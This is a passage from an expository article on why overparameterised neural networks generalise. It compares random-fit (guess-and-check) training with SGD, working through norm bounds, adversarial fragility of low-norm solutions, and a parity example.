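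Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training inputs gives a set that was just as likely to be drawn as the original. The classifier gets every input in this reversed set wrong, because the signal still contributes 1 but the noise contributes −2. So for any training set there is a classifier, the one learned from its reversed copy, that predicts new data almost perfectly but gets that entire set wrong. A uniform convergence bound has to hold for this classifier too. As expected, the norm bound for linear classifiers is 1.6 here, although the true test error is practically zero.

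The failure depends on having many more dimensions than examples. With a linear teacher in 50 dimensions and 10,000 examples, uniform convergence works well once the student's boundary is a plane, even if the student has far more weights than examples. It also works in Safran and colleagues' one-dimensional setting. Nagarajan and Kolter add that their norm-based bounds behaved better with larger batches, and that their result leaves open whether uniform convergence works for training with weight decay.

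Another approach is to follow training directly, as Brutzkus and Globerson did for pattern detection, and calculate the test error of the network it reaches. Bounds can also use more information about the data. In *Architecture independent generalization bounds for overparametrized deep ReLU networks*, Bapu, Chen and colleagues (2025) derive a bound from the geometry of the training and test sets and the size of the weights and biases. On MNIST, it agreed with the true test error to within 22 per cent on average. Because the bound uses the test set, it is closer to an explanation of the error after the fact than to a guarantee in advance. Their zero-loss networks also come from an explicit construction, not from gradient descent.

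### Accurate but easy to fool

Low weight norm can give a network low test error and still leave it vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to cause a mistake. Suppose the inputs form 100 tight clusters, 50 per class, whose centres are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. The lowest-norm network has one positive neuron along the sum of the positive centres and one negative neuron along the sum of the negative centres. It outputs 1 at each positive centre and −1 at each negative centre, so it classifies new inputs from the same clusters correctly.

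We can change an input at a positive centre by subtracting 0.01 times every positive centre and adding 0.01 times every negative one. The positive neuron's response then falls from 1 to 0.5 and the negative neuron's rises from 0 to 0.5, so the output is zero. Any larger step in this direction flips the prediction. The change has length only 0.1, while the centres are 1.41 apart. A random change of the same length in 10,000 dimensions would alter the output by only about 0.01, so ordinary test data do not reveal the weakness.

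A network would be more robust if each centre had its own neuron, with a bias that made the neuron respond only when the input's inner product with that centre was above ½. No change shorter than 0.5 could then flip a prediction at a centre. But even without counting the biases, the sum of |a_j|‖w_j‖ would be 200, compared with 14 for the two shared neurons, so a preference for low norm favours the shared neurons.

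Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved in 2022 that gradient flow leads two-layer ReLU networks to fragile solutions of this kind in some settings where robust ones exist. Frei and colleagues showed in 2023 that the same solutions also generalise well when the data form nearly perpendicular clusters. The fragility does not count against low norm as an explanation of test error, because test error is an average over unaltered inputs. But better optimisation would not remove the fragility, since a training method that minimised the norm exactly would have the same weakness.

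## Whether gradient descent is needed for good generalisation

In the explanation based on the margin and alignment theorems, gradient descent selects a good fit from among many bad ones. A rival explanation is that nearly all the weight settings that fit the training data also predict well, so any method that finds a fit will generalise. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) called this the volume hypothesis, which holds that good solutions fill a much larger volume of weight space than bad ones.

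Minima can differ enormously in volume in high dimensions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that a minimum twice as flat along each of N weights has 2^N times the volume. With 10,000 weights, being just 1 per cent wider in every direction multiplies the volume by about 10^43. Bad fits can therefore exist but be almost impossible to find by chance.

To test this, Chiang and colleagues used a training method they called guess-and-check. It draws all the weights at random, checks whether the network classifies every training example correctly, and starts again if it does not. The result is a random draw from all the networks that fit the training data, so the method does not favour any of them.

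### Why a random fit can generalise

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proved that guess-and-check generalises when a narrow teacher labels the data. Its authors include Alon Brutzkus, who co-wrote the papers on clustering with linear teachers, XOR and read-once formulas, and Daniel Soudry and Nathan Srebro, whose earlier work supports the view that the optimiser matters for generalisation.

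Let p be the probability that a student with random weights computes the same function as the teacher on all inputs. In the proof, we imagine writing down the list of guesses before seeing the training data.

1. The chance that none of the first T guesses equals the teacher is (1 − p)^T. This is at most δ₁ if T is about ln(1/δ₁)/p.
2. A guess that equals the teacher fits every possible training set, so the search stops at or before that guess. The chosen network is then one of the first T.
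3. The counting bound from the previous section now applies to these T guesses. With probability at least 1 − δ₂, every guess that fits n random examples has a test error below ε if n = (ln T + ln(1/δ₂))/ε.

Since T is roughly 1/p, ln T is roughly −ln p. The failure probabilities enter only through logarithms, and the exact theorem says that

n = (−ln p + 3 ln(2/δ))/ε

examples are enough for a test error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. It counts the networks that the search is likely to try, which can be far fewer than the networks the student can express.

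### What spare neurons cost

This helps only if p is not too small. Buzaglo and colleagues let each weight take one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. In a two-layer network without biases, a wide student computes the same function as the teacher if some of its neurons copy the teacher's neurons and all the others have an output weight of zero, whatever their input weights.

Suppose the inputs have 50 dimensions, the teacher has four neurons, the student has 1,000, and each weight is stored in 8 bits, so Q = 256. Copying the teacher fixes 204 weights, and switching off the other 996 neurons fixes 996 more. The remaining 49,800 weights can take any value. The probability p is therefore at least 256^(−1,200), and −ln p is at most 6,654. The table compares the resulting bound for δ = 0.01 with two counts from the previous section.

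| Basis of the bound | Numbers to specify | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All student weights | 51,000 | none (above 1) | none (above 1) |
| Random fit, four-neuron teacher | 1,200 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Trained network with four directions | 204 | 11% | 1.1% |

Each extra student neuron adds 51 weights but raises the count for a random fit by only one. The bound still gets worse with width, so it explains why extra neurons do little harm but not why they might help.

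In deeper networks, spare neurons require more parameters to take specific values. Each neuron that copies the teacher must have a zero weight for every spare neuron in the layer below. Between two hidden layers with a student width of 1,000 and a teacher width of 10, copying the teacher fixes 10,010 of about a million parameters. If each neuron also has a trainable scaling factor, setting that factor to zero can cancel all the neuron's incoming weights, and the count falls to 2,100. Many practical networks have such factors because they use batch normalisation.

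The argument depends on redundancy. Buzaglo and colleagues compare a network's weights to a fixed-length string of bits in which everything after the first "END" has no effect. A short program followed by "END" leaves most of the string free, so a random string is much more likely to contain a given short program than a given long one. If each program corresponded to exactly one string, uniform sampling would favour none of them.

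The theorem also needs a narrow teacher that labels everything correctly. For a ResNet-18 with 2-bit weights and a test error of 30 per cent on ImageNet, Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that the bound would match that error if the teacher had an eighth as many channels in each layer, or about 241,000 parameters. They cannot check whether such a teacher exists, and they note that no network has reached zero test error even on MNIST.

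### Continuous weights and wrong labels

With continuous weights, the probability of copying a teacher exactly is usually zero. Buzaglo and colleagues handled this for two-layer leaky ReLU networks by requiring the training inputs to lie some distance from the boundaries of the teacher's neurons. For Gaussian inputs, that distance was close to the limit of numerical precision, so the bound was no better than the one for discrete weights.

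Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended the result to ReLU networks of any depth, with weights drawn uniformly from an interval. Their spare neurons have strongly negative biases and small incoming weights, so they never switch on and their outgoing weights are free. The neurons that copy the teacher only need weights close to the teacher's. How close depends on how much small changes in the weights alter the teacher's output. For a teacher of width w and depth d and a student of width W and depth D, the error is at most of order

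wdWD/n,

up to logarithmic factors. Here "error" means the share of inputs on which the student's numerical output misses the target by more than a set tolerance.

Madhow and Wang's method also covers training sets with m corrupted labels, which the student has to fit too. The proof adds a small network that produces a narrow spike at each corrupted example, and the bound becomes W(wD + m)d/n. The bound is weak for wide networks. If 1 per cent of the labels are corrupted and the student has width 100, the term Wm/n alone is 1. They present random fits as a way to isolate the architecture's contribution, and call the learning rule itself unrealistic.

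### Random search against SGD

Guess-and-check is feasible only for tiny training sets. If each guess labelled the examples by coin toss, fitting 16 of them would take about 65,000 attempts and fitting 32 would take 4.3 billion. Chiang and colleagues therefore used between 2 and 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. Their network was a version of LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. It was flexible enough to classify all the training images correctly and all 10,000 test images wrongly.

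They compared networks with similar training losses, after rescaling each layer to a standard norm, and found that random fits predicted about as well as networks trained with SGD and much better than linear models. They acknowledge that without matching the losses, SGD did much better, because most random fits had higher losses.

For larger training sets and more classes, Chiang and colleagues replaced guess-and-check with searches that use no gradients, such as pattern search, which changes one weight at a time. Test accuracy was again similar to that of SGD, which shows that good generalisation does not require gradients. Chiang and colleagues say that the results do not directly support the volume hypothesis, because these searches move step by step from a starting point and so do not sample all fits equally.

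Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* and attributed the apparent tie between the methods to SGD's starting weights. They used each method to produce 2,000 LeNets that correctly classified the same 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. SGD ran for 60 epochs without weight decay or data augmentation.

| Method | Random weights | Average test accuracy |
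|---|---|---|
| Guess-and-check | Uniform from −1 to 1 | 82.8% |
| SGD | Uniform from −1 to 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD | Standard (Kaiming) scale | 96.3% |

Weights between −1 and 1 are large for this network and produce large outputs. Once SGD classifies the examples correctly, the cross-entropy loss is almost zero and the gradients vanish, so training in effect stops while the margin is still small. Kaiming initialisation, a common default, avoids this by scaling the weights to the size of each layer. The scale does not affect guess-and-check, because it does not change a ReLU network's predictions.

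The two groups also disagree about comparing networks at the same loss. Peleg and Hein found that the normalised losses reached by properly initialised SGD and by guess-and-check barely overlapped. When they stopped SGD after one epoch to create an overlap, SGD still had higher average accuracy at the same loss.

In another experiment, Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already classified every training image correctly, but further training improved test accuracy in almost every case, to about the level of ordinary SGD. Margin maximisation predicts this improvement. The result also means that SGD finds the best fits even though they occupy only a small part of the volume.

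The 82.8 per cent accuracy of random fits makes the architecture look more successful when compared with guessing than when compared with SGD. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so random fits achieve 71 per cent of SGD's improvement over guessing. But their error rate is 17.2 per cent, compared with 3.7 per cent for SGD. Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem cannot explain either error rate, because with 16 examples it never guarantees an error below 47 per cent, however small the teacher is.

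Experiments have not yet settled whether gradient descent is needed for good generalisation. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes the existing results as seemingly contradictory, contrasting the poor generalisation found with random sampling with the results of experiments based on molecular dynamics.

### Width and depth

Wider networks often predict better, as Neyshabur and colleagues found in 2014. Peleg and Hein tested whether this also holds for randomly sampled networks that fit the training data. They varied the width of a LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each training set size, they collected 100 networks per method and repeated this with four different training sets.

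Networks trained with SGD became more accurate as width increased in every case. Random networks that fit the data stayed at about the same accuracy, apart from a slight improvement for the narrowest LeNets on CIFAR-10, and the probability that a random network fits the data did not change with width. The wider SGD networks also had larger margins, measured as the output divided by its greatest sensitivity to changes in the input. In these experiments, the benefit of extra width comes from SGD, while the architecture explains why the extra width does no harm.

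Chiang and colleagues reported that random fits improve with width at a given normalised loss. Peleg and Hein reproduced this trend but attributed it to the normalisation, which divides the output by the product of the layers' norms and so makes losses incomparable between widths. When they used their own normalisation, the trend reversed. Average accuracy, which needs no normalisation, stayed flat as width increased.

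Random networks that fit the training data became less accurate as layers were added, while the accuracy of networks trained with SGD either fell or stayed the same. Deeper random networks were also less likely to fit the data. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture, but they do not claim that depth is harmful with more data. In matrix factorisation, guess-and-check provably generalises worse as width grows and better as depth grows, so the effect of depth in these experiments may not hold for other models.

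### Norm, clustering and starting scale

A network chosen at random from those that fit the data almost certainly does not have a low norm. In the example with 1,000 student neurons, suppose each weight can take 256 values, evenly spaced between −1 and 1. Networks that fit the data make up at least e^(−6,654) of all weight settings, while networks with less than half the typical norm make up less than e^(−26,000). Even if every low-norm network fitted the data, fewer than one in e^(19,000) of the networks that fit would have a norm that low. A similar count rules out tight clusters among the 1,000 weight vectors.

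Low norm and clustering are not necessary for good generalisation. With enough examples from a narrow teacher, a randomly sampled network that fits them predicts well even though its norm is high and its neurons point in all directions. But the volume hypothesis cannot explain why trained networks so often have low norm and clustered weights. Town and colleagues proved that, for perpendicular inputs, gradient flow can bring the norm within a constant factor of the minimum, which random sampling would almost never do.

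| | Random fits | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | About that of a random network | Near the minimum in some settings with small starting weights |
| Clustering | Almost never | Common with small starting weights |
| Effect of starting scale on predictions | None for ReLU networks without biases | Large |
| Effect of extra width on test accuracy | Little, in small experiments | Usually positive |

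Varying the scale of the starting weights is the clearest way to distinguish the two accounts, because the architecture and data can stay the same. With a linear teacher, Sarussi and colleagues got a straight boundary from small starting weights and a bent one from large ones. Peleg and Hein found that the scale can change test accuracy by almost 13 percentage points. If the volume of good fits determined the outcome, SGD should have done equally well at both scales.

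Buzaglo and colleagues argue that bad fits are so rare that an algorithm would need a strong bias towards them to generalise poorly. In the earlier case with 100,000 training examples, their theorem implies that fits with a test error above 10 per cent almost always make up less than 10^(−240) of all fits. However, rarity alone does not guarantee that a training algorithm will avoid bad fits, because gradient descent regularly finds low-norm fits, which are also extremely rare.

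### A preference without a restriction

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that good generalisation needs a flexible model with a mild preference for simple solutions, which he calls a soft inductive bias. This preference can come from an explicit penalty or from the architecture, so it is broader than the implicit bias of an algorithm.

His main example is a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty on its coefficients that increases with the power of x. The model uses high powers only if the data require them. Across three problems and a range of training set sizes, it predicted at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial. This result does not depend on neural networks or gradient descent.

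Wilson supports the argument with a bound that gives each possible function h a weight P(h), chosen before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

The term ln(1/P(h)) plays the same role as −ln p for random fits. If P gives more weight to functions with a short description, one can bound this term by measuring how far a trained network can be compressed. If a network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images compressed to 10 kilobytes, its test error would be at most about 15 percentage points above its training error.

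The bound holds however the network was found, so it can show that a solution is simple enough to generalise but not what made it simple. Wilson also suggests that extra parameters are a source of soft preference. Peleg and Hein's experiments qualify this, because extra width improved generalisation in networks trained with SGD but made little difference to randomly sampled networks that fit the training data.

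### When random search would need fewer examples

Parity shows that gradient descent can also be the less efficient learner. Take the parity of five bits out of 100. A teacher with five ReLU neurons can compute it from the sum s of the five bits:

−1 + σ(s + 5) − 2σ(s + 3) + 2σ(s + 1) − 2σ(s − 1) + 2σ(s − 3).

The teacher's weights are all whole numbers between −8 and 7, so 16 possible values per weight are enough. A student with 1,000 neurons computes the same function as the teacher if 1,506 of its weights and biases have the right values. If p is the probability that a random student does so, −ln p is at most 4,176. By Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem, a randomly drawn student that fits about 42,000 examples then has a test error below 10 per cent with 99 per cent probability. SGD would need around 100 million examples, according to the conjecture that Glasgow describes.

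The guarantee for guess-and-check has no practical use here, because by the same calculation the method could need up to 10^1,813 guesses on average. SGD needs far more examples but can process 100 million of them.
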